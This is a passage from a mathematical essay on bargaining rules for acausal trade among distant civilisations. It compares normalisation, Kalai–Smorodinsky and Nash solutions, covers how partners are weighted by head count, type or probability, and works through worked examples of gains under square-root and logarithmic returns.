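Oesterheld illustrates the problem with equal ranges using a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. Suppose the millionaire has 100 units of a resource, the beggar has 1, and whenever either spends *r* units on one party's goals, that party gets √*r*. Without a deal, the millionaire gets 10 and the beggar gets 1. Their utility functions are mirror images, so they have the same range, and the same variance if every way of dividing the resources counts equally. With equal weights, each spends half of what they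 have on each party's goals, and both end up with about 7.8. The millionaire would lose 2.2 and so would refuse. Both would gain if the millionaire instead spent 1 unit on the beggar's goals and the beggar spent a quarter of a unit on the millionaire's, which would give them about 10.4 and 1.9.

Oesterheld suggests making the gains proportional to the resources that each value system contributes. This would help the millionaire, but trouble can also come from what each player can do for the other, as in Treutlein's example against variance normalisation. That example is weak, because player 1 already gets its best possible outcome without a deal and so cannot gain from any compromise. In a case without this defect, player 1 can give up 1 to give player 2 a gain of 3, and player 2 can give up 0.1 to give player 1 a gain of 0.5.

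| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 acts | −1 | 3 |
| Only player 2 acts | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Both act | −0.5 | 2.9 |

If the four outcomes count equally, the standard deviations are 0.56 for player 1 and 1.50 for player 2. On the normalised scales, player 1 loses 1.79 by acting and player 2 gains 2.00, so player 1 should act to maximise the sum. Player 2 should act too, because it loses 0.07 and player 1 gains 0.89. On the original scales, player 1 then ends up at −0.5 and player 2 at 2.9. Normalising to equal ranges leads to the same result. But both players would expect to gain if player 2 always acted and player 1 acted with a probability of only 0.2. Player 1's expected gain would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and player 2's would be 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

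No other choice of fixed weights solves the problem by itself. If player 1's weight is less than three times player 2's, maximizing the weighted sum requires player 1 to act every time, and player 1 loses. If it is more than three times as large, player 1 never acts, while player 2 still does and loses 0.1. At exactly three times, the sum is the same however often player 1 acts, so something other than the weights has to determine how often player 1 acts. Oesterheld notices the same problem in his cake example, where three people already own known amounts of two flavours. Unless there is a tie, maximizing a weighted sum gives each flavour entirely to one person, so somebody who owned cake ends up with none.

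For these reasons, Oesterheld tries to define neutrality more directly, as everyone expecting the same gain from the compromise. Comparing these gains still requires a common scale, but a badly chosen scale would now only divide the gains unevenly, and everyone would still get some. He leaves open when there are weights that make the expected gains equal.

### Agreeing before knowing one's position

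Defenders of normalisation can reply that player 1 is judging the rule too late, and that it might have been glad to accept the rule before it knew it would be player 1.

In an example from Oesterheld, two agents will each get control of a distant cake machine, but they don't yet know which flavour it makes. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each will be able to send either one unit of cake to itself or 1.2 units to the other. Suppose a unit of an agent's favourite flavour is worth 2 to it, a unit of the other flavour is worth 1, and both flavours are equally likely. Each agent then expects 1.5 if both keep their own cake, and 1.8 if each sends cake to the other. If they instead maximise the sum of their utilities, weighted equally, all 2.2 units go to whoever prefers the flavour, and each expects 2.2.

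Now the machine turns out to make vanilla. Under equal weights the strawberry lover gets nothing, though it could have had a unit by keeping its own cake. If the agents now normalised their variances again, the strawberry lover's weight would double, and each would send its cake to the other. Both would then be better off than with no deal. But a day earlier, both would have preferred to stick with equal weights. Oesterheld concludes that agents should be *updateless*, meaning they should follow the policy that looked best before they learned their own situation.

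The same reasoning can defend the normalised sum for players 1 and 2. Suppose a party thinks it equally likely to end up in either position, and the numbers in the table measure its own utility in both. If both players act, its expected utility is (−0.5 + 2.9)/2 = 1.2, compared with only 0.4 under the deal that benefits both players.

Treutlein replies that even an updateless agent has prior beliefs, and the trade must be worthwhile according to those. A party that assigns probability *p* to being player 1 expects to gain 2.9 − 3.4*p* when both players act, which is positive only if *p* is below about 85 percent. A party that has always been 90 percent sure of being player 1 would expect to lose 0.16, and it has no earlier, less certain beliefs that would make the trade worthwhile.

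Both sides have a point, and the dispute depends on how much partners know when they settle on a rule. Oesterheld doubts that learning would shift the weights much, because an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions that others face throughout the multiverse. Partners could therefore quite plausibly be ignorant of their own positions. But some disadvantages follow from the values themselves. The agent who longs for a nearly unattainable state can predict, without surveying the multiverse, that equal ranges will do little for it. Its refusal also matters to agents who would profit from the rule. Oesterheld observes that an agent who accepts a rule because the rule favours it learns little about what disadvantaged agents will do, since they cannot reason the same way.

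### Scaling by the best attainable gain

The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which two economists proposed in 1975, also puts the parties on a common scale, but it starts that scale at the disagreement point. Zero is what a party gets without a deal, and 1 is the best it could get from any feasible outcome. The solution then gives every party the same fraction of its best attainable gain, and picks the Pareto optimal outcome where this holds:

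$$\frac{x_i - d_i}{U_i - d_i} = \frac{x_j - d_j}{U_j - d_j} \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

Here *U<sub>i</sub>* is party *i*'s best feasible utility, and *x<sub>i</sub>* and *d<sub>i</sub>* are its utilities with and without the deal. All parties' gains rise from zero together, so nobody loses. Players 1 and 2 could gain at most 0.5 and 3. In the solution, player 2 always acts and player 1 acts about 34 percent of the time. Player 1 gains about 0.16 and player 2 about 0.93, or 31 percent of the maximum for each.

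Like the other scales, this one depends on which outcomes we include. Alice and Bob from the first section have 10 and 5 units to spend, and get utilities of 10 and 3.16 without a deal. If both spent everything on Alice, she would get 15, and if both spent everything on Bob, he would get about 7.63. With these maxima, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 10.96 and 4.02. But we might exclude outcomes that leave either party worse off than no deal, because that party would never agree to them. The maxima then fall to 12.5 and 4.47, and the solution moves to about 11.30 and 3.85, which is almost exactly the Nash solution.

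The rule assumes that a party with better possibilities should get more out of the deal. Treutlein doesn't share this idea of fairness. He thinks comparing how much each party gains only makes sense when they have a common currency such as money, which partners with arbitrary values lack.

He also mentions problems with extending the rule beyond two parties. To see one, suppose a project can benefit either party 1 or party 2 by 1 unit, and benefits party 3 by 1 unit in both cases. The parties can choose by coin toss, and without a deal they all get nothing. Each party's best attainable gain is 1, so the rule requires their gains to be equal. But parties 1 and 2 can get at most half a unit each on average, while every Pareto optimal outcome gives party 3 the full unit. No Pareto optimal outcome therefore satisfies the formula, and the parties can equalise their gains only by throwing away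 some of party 3's, which benefits no one. With billions of partners, some of whom benefit from almost anything the others do, such cases would presumably be common. Treutlein also objects that two partners with identical values get no larger a share under the rule than one would.

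## Should partners be counted by head, by type or by probability?

Suppose a million agents scattered across the universe share one value system, and one other agent has values of its own. A deal among all of them could treat the million as one party or as a million parties. Bargaining theory doesn't settle which, because its two best-known solutions differ on this.

Treutlein compares them in an example with three players. Players 1 and 2 have the same utility function, player 3 has a different one, and each produces one unit for its own values. Without a deal, players 1 and 2 get 2 each, because each also benefits from the other's unit, and player 3 gets 1. If all three cooperate, there is one extra unit to divide. If a share *s* goes to the values of players 1 and 2, they each gain *s* and player 3 gains 1 − *s*.

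Every player's best attainable gain is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them all the same gain. Each value system gets half the unit, and the players end up with (2.5, 2.5, 1.5). Adding a million more players with the values of players 1 and 2 would not change this split. The Nash solution maximises the product of the three gains, *s*²(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share going to the values of players 1 and 2. The product is largest at *s* = 2/3, which gives the players about (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). (Treutlein's text mistakenly gives the last figure as 2.3.) With *k* players on one side and one on the other, the product is *s<sup>k</sup>*(1 − *s*), which is largest at *s* = *k*/(*k* + 1), so a lone agent facing a million like-minded agents would get about a millionth of the surplus.

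Treutlein thinks the even split is wrong because players 1 and 2 would each get a third of the unit if they had distinct goals, so together they should get two thirds. But with distinct goals, player 1's share would do nothing for player 2. Here both benefit from everything that goes to their shared values, so under the Nash solution each gains twice as much as it would with distinct goals. One could equally say that players 1 and 2 are lucky to agree and need no extra share.

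### Copies as exponents

The Nash solution follows from a few axioms. One of them, symmetry, requires that parties in interchangeable positions gain equally. Without it, the other axioms also allow weighted versions of the solution, in which each party's gain has an exponent. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) shows that replicating the players in the symmetric solution produces exactly these weighted versions.

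To see why, suppose seven copies of party 1 bargain with three copies of party 2, and all copies of a party get the same utility. The symmetric solution multiplies ten gains:

$$(x_1 - d_1)^7\,(x_2 - d_2)^3$$

Taking the tenth root doesn't move the maximum, and it leaves exponents of 0.7 and 0.3. Giving a party an exponent of 0.7 is therefore the same as counting it as seven of ten bargainers.

Alice and Bob from the first section show how much copies can matter. With one of each, the Nash solution gives Alice a utility of about 11.31 and Bob about 3.84. If Bob has a duplicate who wants the same things but has nothing to spend, Alice's utility falls to about 10.90 and Bob's rises to 4.05. With nine such duplicates, the figures are 10.26 and 4.35. Bob and enough duplicates can take nearly all of the gains, but they can never push Alice below the 10 she would get on her own.

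None of these duplicates contributed anything. If the terms of a deal depend on head count, a civilisation could improve its terms by filling its planet with supporters, even if they never do anything for anyone else.

### Why counting each type once fails

The obvious alternative is to give each value system one seat, but value systems have no natural boundaries. A million agents with exactly the same values would share one seat, but they would get a million seats if their values differed very slightly. It is even easier to increase the number of types in Treutlein's sense, because types also depend on what an agent is able to do.

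John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten found a rule that avoids this. They were thinking about two parties who are unsure about each other. A seller, say, may not know whether the buyer is desperate or patient. They treat each possible buyer as a separate bargainer, although only one of them is actually in the room. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, derive from a set of axioms that the parties should maximise a generalised Nash product. In the version that Treutlein adapts to many players, it is

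$$\max_{x \in F,\; x \ge d}\ \prod_{t \in T} (x_t - d_t)^{p(t)}$$

where *T* is the set of types, *x<sub>t</sub>* is the utility that an agent of type *t* expects from the deal, *d<sub>t</sub>* is what it expects without one, and *p*(*t*) is the prior probability of its type. If the buyer is desperate with a probability of 0.2, the desperate buyer's gain has an exponent of 0.2.

One of the axioms is a test of what happens when somebody redraws the borders. Take a type with probability *p* and divide it into two types with the same options and utilities, one with probability *νp* and the other with (1 − *ν*)*p*, where *ν* is any fraction between 0 and 1. Nothing real has changed, so the deal should not change either. Both halves have the same gain *g*, and their factors in the product combine to give the factor of the original type:

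$$g^{\nu p} \cdot g^{(1-\nu) p} = g^{p}$$

Counting each type once fails this test. Suppose two equally probable types divide one unit, so each gets half. If we split the first type into those who live on planets with rings and those who live on planets without, and count each of the three types once, we maximise *s*²(1 − *s*) again. The first type's values then get two thirds, a gain of a sixth of the surplus from the split alone. If we instead use the probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 as exponents, the first type's values still get half.

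Counting partners by type seems to have a decisive defect, since partners who can't talk would also have to agree on where to draw every border between types.

 A me-too type, one that differs from an existing type in name only, should bring its values no extra weight.

Probability weights are also closer to counting heads than they look. Among *n* agents, the expected number of type *t* is *n* times *p*(*t*), so each type's exponent is proportional to its expected number of agents. Treutlein gives this as a reason to find the weights fair, because a more probable type is expected to occupy more universes.

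However, the support for these weights has gaps. Harsanyi and Selten's result covers only two players. Treutlein believes it can be extended to his model, but he does not extend it, and he found no closer result in the literature. Any measure whose parts add up to the whole also passes the splitting test. For example, if we weight types by their resources, dividing a type that owns 10 units into two that own 5 each changes nothing. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, also generalises Nash's solution to the same kind of problem from different axioms, so partners looking for the one rule that economists everywhere would discover may find two.

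### What happens when parties merge

Some bargaining theorists count a group as one player. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues treat a coalition as an "institutional player" whose preferences combine those of its members. Firms, unions and states often bargain this way.

Forming a coalition can leave its members worse off. Three people who divide a dollar under the Nash solution get a third each, if they value money equally and get nothing without a deal. If two of them merge into one bargainer, there are two parties and each gets half, which leaves the merged pair with a quarter of a dollar per person. This is Harsanyi's *joint-bargaining paradox*, in which people lose bargaining strength by joining forces when one would expect them to gain it. Chae and Heidhues find that forming a coalition is unprofitable whenever the bargaining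 is "pure", meaning that nobody gets anything unless everybody agrees.

In acausal trade, whoever models the deal decides whether partners are merged, for example by listing "those who want to reduce suffering" as one party. The paradox shows that merging partners this way reduces their combined share. A merged pair avoids this loss if it keeps an exponent of 2, because it then still gets two thirds of the dollar.

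One can still argue for counting like-minded agents only once. A bargainer has influence because it can refuse. In Treutlein's model, all agents of a type choose the same action, so a million identical agents make a single decision about whether to refuse. Refusing would withdraw a million agents' worth of help, but the model already includes this in the feasible set and the disagreement point. On this view, exponents based on numbers count the same advantage twice. I find no answer to this argument in the axioms, because they constrain how weights behave when types split but don't justify giving weight to numbers at all.

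The paradox also depends on the bargaining being pure, meaning that a single refusal blocks the deal for everyone. A deal among billions of strangers is not pure, because the rest could go ahead without the one who refused. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues find that cable operators who negotiate with broadcasters in two separate markets can gain bargaining power by merging across those markets.

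### Candidate measures

When parties divide a fixed surplus, as in the three-player example, and no two of them share values, the weighted Nash solution gives each value system a share equal to its exponent, provided the exponents add up to one. This makes it easy to compare measures. Suppose there are three value systems with different numbers of supporters:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 600 | 300 | 100 |
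| Resources per agent | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Chance that an agent takes part | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| **Share of the surplus** | | | |
| Each value system counts once | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| By number of agents | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| By total resources | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| By expected number of participants | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Each value system gets its largest share under a different measure.

Even the number of agents is ambiguous. Each player in Treutlein's model is a universe containing one civilisation, so a civilisation of a trillion people counts as much as one of a thousand. Counting individuals instead would give a very different result.

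Weighting partners by their resources has some support. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a self-described unpolished post, proposes that value systems should benefit equally, "weighted in proportion to how prevalent and powerful the proponents are". But the disagreement point already favours the powerful. The millionaire and the beggar from the previous section have 100 units and 1 unit, and get utilities of 10 and 1 without a deal. With equal exponents, the Nash solution gives them utilities of about 10.58 and 3.02. With exponents proportional to their resources, it gives them about 10.95 and 1.09, so the beggar gains almost nothing.

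Probability has to mean the *prior* probability, which agents assign before they take their own type into account. An agent that finds itself with certain values may take this as evidence that such values are common. If agents used these later estimates as exponents, they would arrive at different weights. A single number also doesn't capture everything about how a type might exist. One type may be certain to make up 1 percent of the population, while another has a 1 percent chance of being the entire population. Both get a probability of 1 percent, but if the second type exists, it has no one with different values to trade with.

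The probability that a partner cooperates matters because helping one who doesn't brings nothing in return. Treutlein divides each type into cooperators and others, and assumes that what the others do is independent of what the cooperators choose. A cooperator's choice to help the others is then no evidence that they will help back. He shows that in a large population, doubting whether a type cooperates has the same effect as believing that the type is rarer. Cooperators may also be unrepresentative. CLR points out that people whose priorities conflict with what most others pursue may think about cooperation more often and so discover the idea earlier. Later civilisations may contain more agents who reason about cooperation.

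Agents will be tempted to prefer whichever measure suits them. CLR's post uses the term "superrationalizing" for a related mistake, in which an agent believes it is following a rule everyone would adopt but chose the rule because of something peculiar to its own situation. For example, agents with rare values might decide that every value system should count equally, and expect the majority to reason the same way. But the majority doesn't share their reason for choosing that rule, and might count by head instead.

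Such a disagreement also wastes gains. In the round example from the second section, suppose one agent weights two value systems 9 to 1, in proportion to their numbers, and the other weights them equally. The value systems then get totals of about 1.70 and 0.82, and both totals could be 6 percent higher if the agents used the same weights. With one extremely common value system and a hundred rare ones, if one agent serves almost only the common one and the other serves all 101 equally, they lose about a quarter of what they could have produced.

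### Partners who might never exist

One could go further and include agents who might have existed but don't. Armstrong discusses these "pre-existence" deals in his series on acausal trade. They extend the idea of agreeing before one knows one's position, because the parties agree as if they did not yet know which of them would exist. Armstrong concludes that all agents would then maximise a single joint utility function. An agent that does exist would therefore serve the values of agents that never existed.

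He regards this as an option but doubts that it works. It is unclear why an agent would accept a deal that gives it nothing when it accepts, or how all possible agents could share a prior. He also asks how much effort agents must make to avoid dealing with logically impossible partners.

The missing prior is a serious problem because the weights depend on it entirely. For every possible agent, there is another with the opposite preferences. If each counts once, their utilities cancel, and the joint function ranks all outcomes equally. The deal can favor one outcome over another only if some possible agents count for more than others, and there is no population we could count to set those weights.

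### Estimating what partners value

Agents who do exist form a population, but nobody can observe it. Oesterheld claims only that we can get "at least weak evidence" about what distant cooperators want. He first narrows the candidates to agents who judge actions by their consequences, care about distant places and have values that others can guess. To estimate their values, he relies mainly on evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. Natural selection presumably operates on other planets too, so some of the pressures that shaped human values may have shaped theirs. But all the evidence comes from one planet, and it bears more directly on which values are possible than on how common they are.

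According to CLR's post, a detailed probabilistic model of everyone's values is too noisy and laborious to consult for every decision. The post suggests simple rules instead, such as helping other cooperators considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and not hurting them for a small gain. These rules don't require exact weights, but the gains are far from the maximum. Agents could also cooperate mostly with the value systems they know, and civilisations full of completely alien values would then probably do the same among themselves. The post considers this arrangement reasonable and efficient.

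In practice, such shortcuts replace the official measure with one that favours value systems that are well known and easy to benefit. Many agents presumably know of simple value systems, such as variants of utilitarianism, but few know of parochial ones. A value system that is rare, obscure or hard to benefit may have a fair weight in theory and still get very little, because hardly anyone notices chances to help it. Oesterheld's main response to this ignorance is to postpone the problem by making sure that our descendants cooperate in this way, since they will be smarter and better at finding out what distant partners want.

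## How much does a party gain if its values are rare?

The size of the surplus in a deal depends on what strangers are likely to want and what they can do for one another, while the weights only set each party's share.

### What a party can expect from strangers

As the first section mentioned, an agent's utility in Treutlein's model is the sum of what it does for itself and what each of the other *n* − 1 agents does for it. An agent of type *t* knows its own contribution, *u<sub>t,t</sub>*, but not the types of the others. Any given stranger has type *t′* with some probability *p*(*t′* | *t*), as judged by an agent of type *t*, and a stranger of that type contributes *u<sub>t′,t</sub>*. Treutlein assumes that these probabilities are the same for every stranger, so all *n* − 1 of them have the same expected contribution:

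$$EU_t = u_{t,t} + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\, u_{t',t}$$

With three agents and two equally likely types, an agent expects two agents of its own type, counting itself, and one of the other. With 1,001 agents, it expects 501 of its own type and 500 of the other. In a large population, the agent's expected utility therefore depends almost entirely on its beliefs about others.

This no longer holds if there are as many types as agents. Among a million agents with a million equally probable types, an agent can expect only about one other to share its values, so without a deal, half of what it gets comes from its own work. Treutlein warns that such a population may behave more like a small one.

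When *n* is large, a deal benefits type *t* if

$$\sum_{t' \neq t} p(t' \mid t)\,\big(u^{\text{deal}}_{t',t} - u^{\text{none}}_{t',t}\big) \;>\; p(t \mid t)\,\big(u^{\text{none}}_{t,t} - u^{\text{deal}}_{t,t}\big)$$

The left side is the extra help from other types. The right side is the loss, including the sacrifices of everyone who shares *t*'s values, because they all join the deal too. If nine in ten agents share the same values and each gives up one unit, each of the remaining agents has to contribute more than nine units for the majority to gain. The number of agents cancels out, so a bigger universe with the same mix of types doesn't turn a bad deal into a good one.

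### When everyone agrees on who is rare

Suppose each agent has one unit of resources, and *r* units spent on a value system produce √*r* for it. With two value systems, an agent can produce *x* for one and *y* for the other as long as *x*² + *y*² = 1, as in the round example from the second section. The figures below are averages per agent. A value system gets zero if nobody works for it, and the percentages depend on this choice of zero point.

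In one of Treutlein's examples, everyone believes a stranger has the first value system with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. Without a deal, the first gets 0.75 and the second gets 0.25. The Nash solution, with each type weighted by its prior probability, raises these to about 0.92 and 0.39. This is a gain of 23 percent for the common values and about 55 percent for the rare ones.

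Rarity alone doesn't prevent a party from gaining. If only one agent in a hundred holds the second value system, the same rule raises its utility by 62 percent, while the common values gain 1 percent. The majority devotes only about 0.03 percent of its resources to the rare values, but it outnumbers the minority 99 to 1, and the first resources devoted to a value system do the most good. With equal weights, the rare values would get more than eight times what they had without a deal.

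### The double decrease

Partners may also disagree about whose values are common. Suppose agents know that 85 percent of the universe has one of two value systems and the rest has the other, but not which is which. An agent with the first system concludes that it is probably the common one, and expects a stranger to share it with a probability of about 3/4. An agent with the second system concludes the same about the second. Each thinks the other's values are probably rare, although both systems were equally likely to be the common one before the agents took their own values into account.

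Let *p* be the probability that a stranger shares one's values, and let it be the same for both types. Without a deal, each type expects *p*. By symmetry, the Nash solution has each agent choose the *x* for its own values and the *y* for the other's that maximise *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. On the round frontier, this makes *x* and *y* proportional to *p* and 1 − *p*, and each type expects

$$\frac{p \cdot p + (1-p)(1-p)}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}} = \sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

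At *p* = 1/2, a party's utility is 0.71 instead of 0.5, a gain of 41 percent. At *p* = 3/4, it is 0.79 instead of 0.75, a gain of only about 5 percent. The share of that utility that comes from the other type falls from 50 percent in the first case to 10 percent in the second.

When partners are rarer, an agent has fewer of them to help it, and each one also helps less because it thinks its help will rarely reach anyone who can return it. Armstrong called this the "double decrease". The factor 1 − *p* appears twice in the term for the other type's help, so when *p* is close to 1, halving the chance of meeting a partner cuts the gain to about a quarter.

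Armstrong's model has two agents that each exist with probability *q*. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by *x*, each further unit lowers its own utility by *x*. An agent that exists stops when this rate reaches *q*. It has then given up *q*²/2 and expects *q*² in return, so it gains *q*²/2. This is half a unit if the partner certainly exists and an eighth if *q* is one half. According to *Acausal trade*, there would be no double decrease if the agents could agree before either existed. Each would then raise the other's utility by a full unit, however small *q* was. But an agent that exists gives up half a unit for this and expects only *q* back, so it loses whenever *q* is below one half. If agents join only when they expect to gain, the double decrease gets worse.

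In a large population, doubting that a type will cooperate has the same effect as believing that the type is rarer, so the same calculation applies. Suppose both value systems are equally common, but agents with the other values are only a third as likely to cooperate as those who share one's own. Three quarters of the expected cooperators then share one's values, and the gain is 5 percent instead of 41. If, as DiGiovanni claims, agents correlate mostly with those who share their values, they therefore gain much less from acausal trade, even if their correlation with others is well above zero.

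### Returns that diminish faster

The double decrease depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein also considers logarithmic returns, where every doubling of the resources spent on a value system adds the same amount of utility. If an agent has *r* units, the Nash solution has it spend *pr* on its own values and (1 − *p*)*r* on the other's. Each type then expects

$$p \log(pr) + (1-p)\log\big((1-p)\,r\big)$$

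compared with *p* log *r* without a deal. One unit of resources yields zero utility, so trade requires (1 − *p*)*r* to be at least 1.

With a billion units per agent, the gain is 93 percent at *p* = 1/2 and 30 percent at *p* = 3/4:

| Chance that a stranger shares one's values | Gain, square root | Received from the other type | Gain, logarithm | Received from the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
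| 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% | 50% |
| 75% | 5.4% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 99% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Partners still spend less on the other type's values as *p* rises, but this barely reduces the gain. At *p* = 3/4, a partner spends 250 million units on those values instead of a billion, and the natural logarithm of that amount falls only from 20.7 to 19.3. The gain therefore falls almost entirely because there are fewer partners. As resources grow, the gain approaches (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is what an agent would get if every partner served its values as fully as like-minded agents do.

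Treutlein names this case "Paretotopia" after an idea of Eric Drexler's. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), Drexler suggested that people on Earth might one day have a thousand times as many resources and would then have much less reason to fight over them. If utility is logarithmic in resources, multiplying a party's resources by a thousand adds 6.9 to its utility, while going from half of the resources to all of them adds only 0.7.

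The large gains depend on the strong assumption that going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from half a billion to a billion. That may be plausible for someone who wants a comfortable life or a few great works of art in each world, but it is much less plausible for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, since a billion units can probably support about twice as many lives as half a billion. The gains are also smaller with only 100 units per agent, about 70 percent at *p* = 1/2 and 17 percent at *p* = 3/4.

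### More than two value systems

Suppose there are *m* equally common types, everyone agrees that they are equally common, and each agent can produce any contributions whose squares add up to one. If all agents serve only themselves, one agent in *m* works for any given value system, which receives an average of 1/*m* per agent. If they all treat the *m* value systems equally, each agent contributes 1/√*m* to every system. Each party's utility therefore rises by a factor of √*m*, which is 1.41 for two types, 10 for a hundred and 1,000 for a million. If there are only about as many agents as types, the factor is roughly half as large, because an agent's own work then adds noticeably to its utility even without a deal.

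Parties with rarer values gain more from trade, but they still end up with less than parties whose values are common. With a hundred types, a deal raises each party's utility from 0.01 to 0.1, while a party whose values everyone shared would get 1 without any trade.

The factor √*m* also requires that an agent consider its own values as rare as all the others. Suppose it still thinks that three quarters of all strangers share its values, but that the remaining quarter is divided evenly among a hundred other types. With square-root returns, the gain is then only 0.06 percent, compared with 5.4 percent when the whole quarter had the same values. Each other type is now a hundred times rarer, so the double decrease makes trade with it about ten thousand times less valuable, and there are only a hundred types to make up for this. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls only from 30 to 22 percent.

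If returns don't diminish and everyone is equally good at serving every value system, a variety of values creates no gains from trade. An agent that splits one unit of resources equally gives 1/*m* to each value system, so each party ends up with 1/*m* per agent, the same as without a deal. Different abilities can still create gains, as in the second section's example of agents who produce 1 unit for their own values or 1.2 for the other's. But at *p* = 0.55, a full swap yields only 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54, less than the 0.55 that each type expects without a deal.

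Some values hardly compete. Armstrong's example in *Acausal trade* is an agent that likes staples and another that likes green objects, who can both make green staples. If neither loses anything by this, every agent serves both value systems in full, and the gain is (1 − *p*)/*p*, the limit that logarithmic returns approach. This compatibility doesn't necessarily extend to further partners. An agent that likes blue objects can make blue staples to satisfy the agent that likes staples, but it competes with the one that likes green objects.

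### Values that strangers can't guess or serve

These calculations assume that agents know which value systems exist and how to benefit them. Simple values have an advantage here, but Armstrong points out that even a simple value can be impossible to serve from a distance. He imagines an agent that wants a network in which every node knows every other node's name. Building a second network elsewhere doesn't help, because its nodes don't know the names in the first.

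He considers values that add up across the universe, such as total happiness, particularly easy to trade with, and values that depend on an average almost impossible to trade with. But a party whose values are easy to benefit won't necessarily gain much. Someone who cares about total happiness may well have nearly linear returns, in which case they have little reason to trade unless others are better at producing happiness.

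Some agents have directly opposed values, such as one that wants more green and one that wants less. They may have nothing to offer each other except not working against each other's values. Agents can also disagree about what counts as a fair deal. Those that accept the widest range of terms will probably have the most partners but gain less from each.

In another part of *Acausal trade*, Armstrong discusses a further problem for very unusual agents. A distant partner knows only statistics about which agents are likely to exist, and an unusual agent can't tell the partner that those statistics are wrong in its case. The agent's own existence is evidence that its type is less rare than it seemed, but only agents of the same type have that evidence, and they already want the same things without a trade. In the √*m* calculation, an agent with one of a million value systems gets nearly all its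 utility from strangers who have thought of its values and set aside a millionth of their resources for them. If those strangers leave its values out and it cooperates anyway, it gives up almost everything and gets nothing back.

An unusual agent also has less reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines one person who gets to decide what humanity does, and who happens to make decisions differently from everyone else. Distant agents deal with humanity based on what humans are usually like, so this person can often defect and lose almost nothing. A community can't exploit this by deliberately appointing such a person, because the appointment would then no longer be unlikely. Armstrong concludes that if every agent is unusual enough and their values are distinct enough, there may be no acausal trade.

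## Does Nash bargaining among many parties become a weighted sum?

The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, whereas Oesterheld proposes maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. Every Nash outcome also maximises a weighted sum, but the weights depend on how much each party gains, so nobody can calculate them before working out the deal.

### The weights inside the product

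Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum:

$$\max_{x \in F,\; x \ge d}\ \sum_{t} \nu_t \log (x_t - d_t)$$

Here *ν<sub>t</sub>* is party *t*'s exponent. It is the same for every party in the ordinary Nash solution and equals the type's prior probability in the version with types.

Let *x*\* be the Nash outcome, let *g<sub>t</sub>* be party *t*'s gain there, and let *x* be any other feasible outcome. If the parties can randomise, they can also move just a small fraction *ε* of the way from *x*\* to *x*. This changes the logarithm of party *t*'s gain by about *ε*(*x<sub>t</sub>* − *x<sub>t</sub>*\*)/*g<sub>t</sub>*. Since *x*\* is the maximum, these changes can't add up to an improvement:

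$$\sum_{t} \frac{\nu_t}{g_t}\,(x_t - x^*_t) \le 0$$

So if each party's weight is its exponent divided by its gain at *x*\*, no feasible outcome has a larger weighted sum than *x*\*. In other words, no alternative would produce a positive average percentage change in the parties' gains.

Alice and Bob from the first section gain about 1.31 and 0.68, so a unit of Bob's utility has about 1.9 times the weight of a unit of Alice's. This matches the trade-off they face, because the last unit of resources that either spends on Bob's goals gives him only 0.52 units of utility and would have given Alice 1 unit. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 100 would divide his weight by 100, so the parties don't need to normalise their utility functions first.

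The weights also differ from the exponents. In Treutlein's example from the last section, where a quarter of all agents have the rarer values, the Nash solution raises the two value systems' utilities from 0.75 and 0.25 to about 0.92 and 0.39. The gains are about 0.172 and 0.137. Dividing the exponents, 3/4 and 1/4, by these gains gives weights of 4.36 and 1.83, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for the exponents.

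If the agents instead used the exponents as weights, 3 to 1, they would end up at about (0.95, 0.32). The rare values would gain only 0.066, less than half of their gain under the Nash solution. Someone who hears that types count in proportion to their probability could easily make this mistake.

### When a small agent can treat the weights as fixed

Suppose two parties with equal exponents have gains of 10 and 40, and an agent can add 0.1 to the first gain by taking 0.3 from the second. This lowers the unweighted sum by 0.2 but raises the product from 400 to 10.1 × 39.7, or about 401. A sum with weights of 1/10 and 1/40 also rises, since 0.1/10 is more than 0.3/40.

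Suppose the agent can do something fifty times as large, adding 5 and taking 15. The product falls to 15 × 25 = 375. Under the old weights the act still counts as an improvement, because 5/10 is more than 15/40, but those weights are outdated once the first party has more and the second has less. If the agent could repeat the small act, it should stop after about 17 times, when the gains are roughly 11.7 and 35. The weights are then 3 to 1, and one more repetition would make no difference to first order.

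For a change of *Δ* in a party's gain, the change in its logarithm is approximately

$$\log\frac{g+\Delta}{g} \approx \frac{\Delta}{g} - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{g}\right)^2$$

Fixed weights capture the first term and leave out the second, so they work well as long as every gain changes by only a small percentage. In a deal among a billion civilisations, one civilisation's actions will rarely change a value system's total gain by much, so each civilisation can take the weights as given and maximise a weighted sum in its own world. The exception is a value system that has gained almost nothing so far, because its weight is enormous and drops quickly once somebody starts to help.

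But in ECL, an agent's decision is evidence about what many others do, so the relevant change may be much larger than the agent's own contribution. If everybody in the example with two value systems uses weights of 3 to 1, the gains are 0.199 and 0.066. Dividing the exponents by these gains gives equal weights, and a single agent that switched to equal weights would raise the product. But if all agents reason this way and switch, both value systems get 0.71, which leaves the common one worse off than with no deal.

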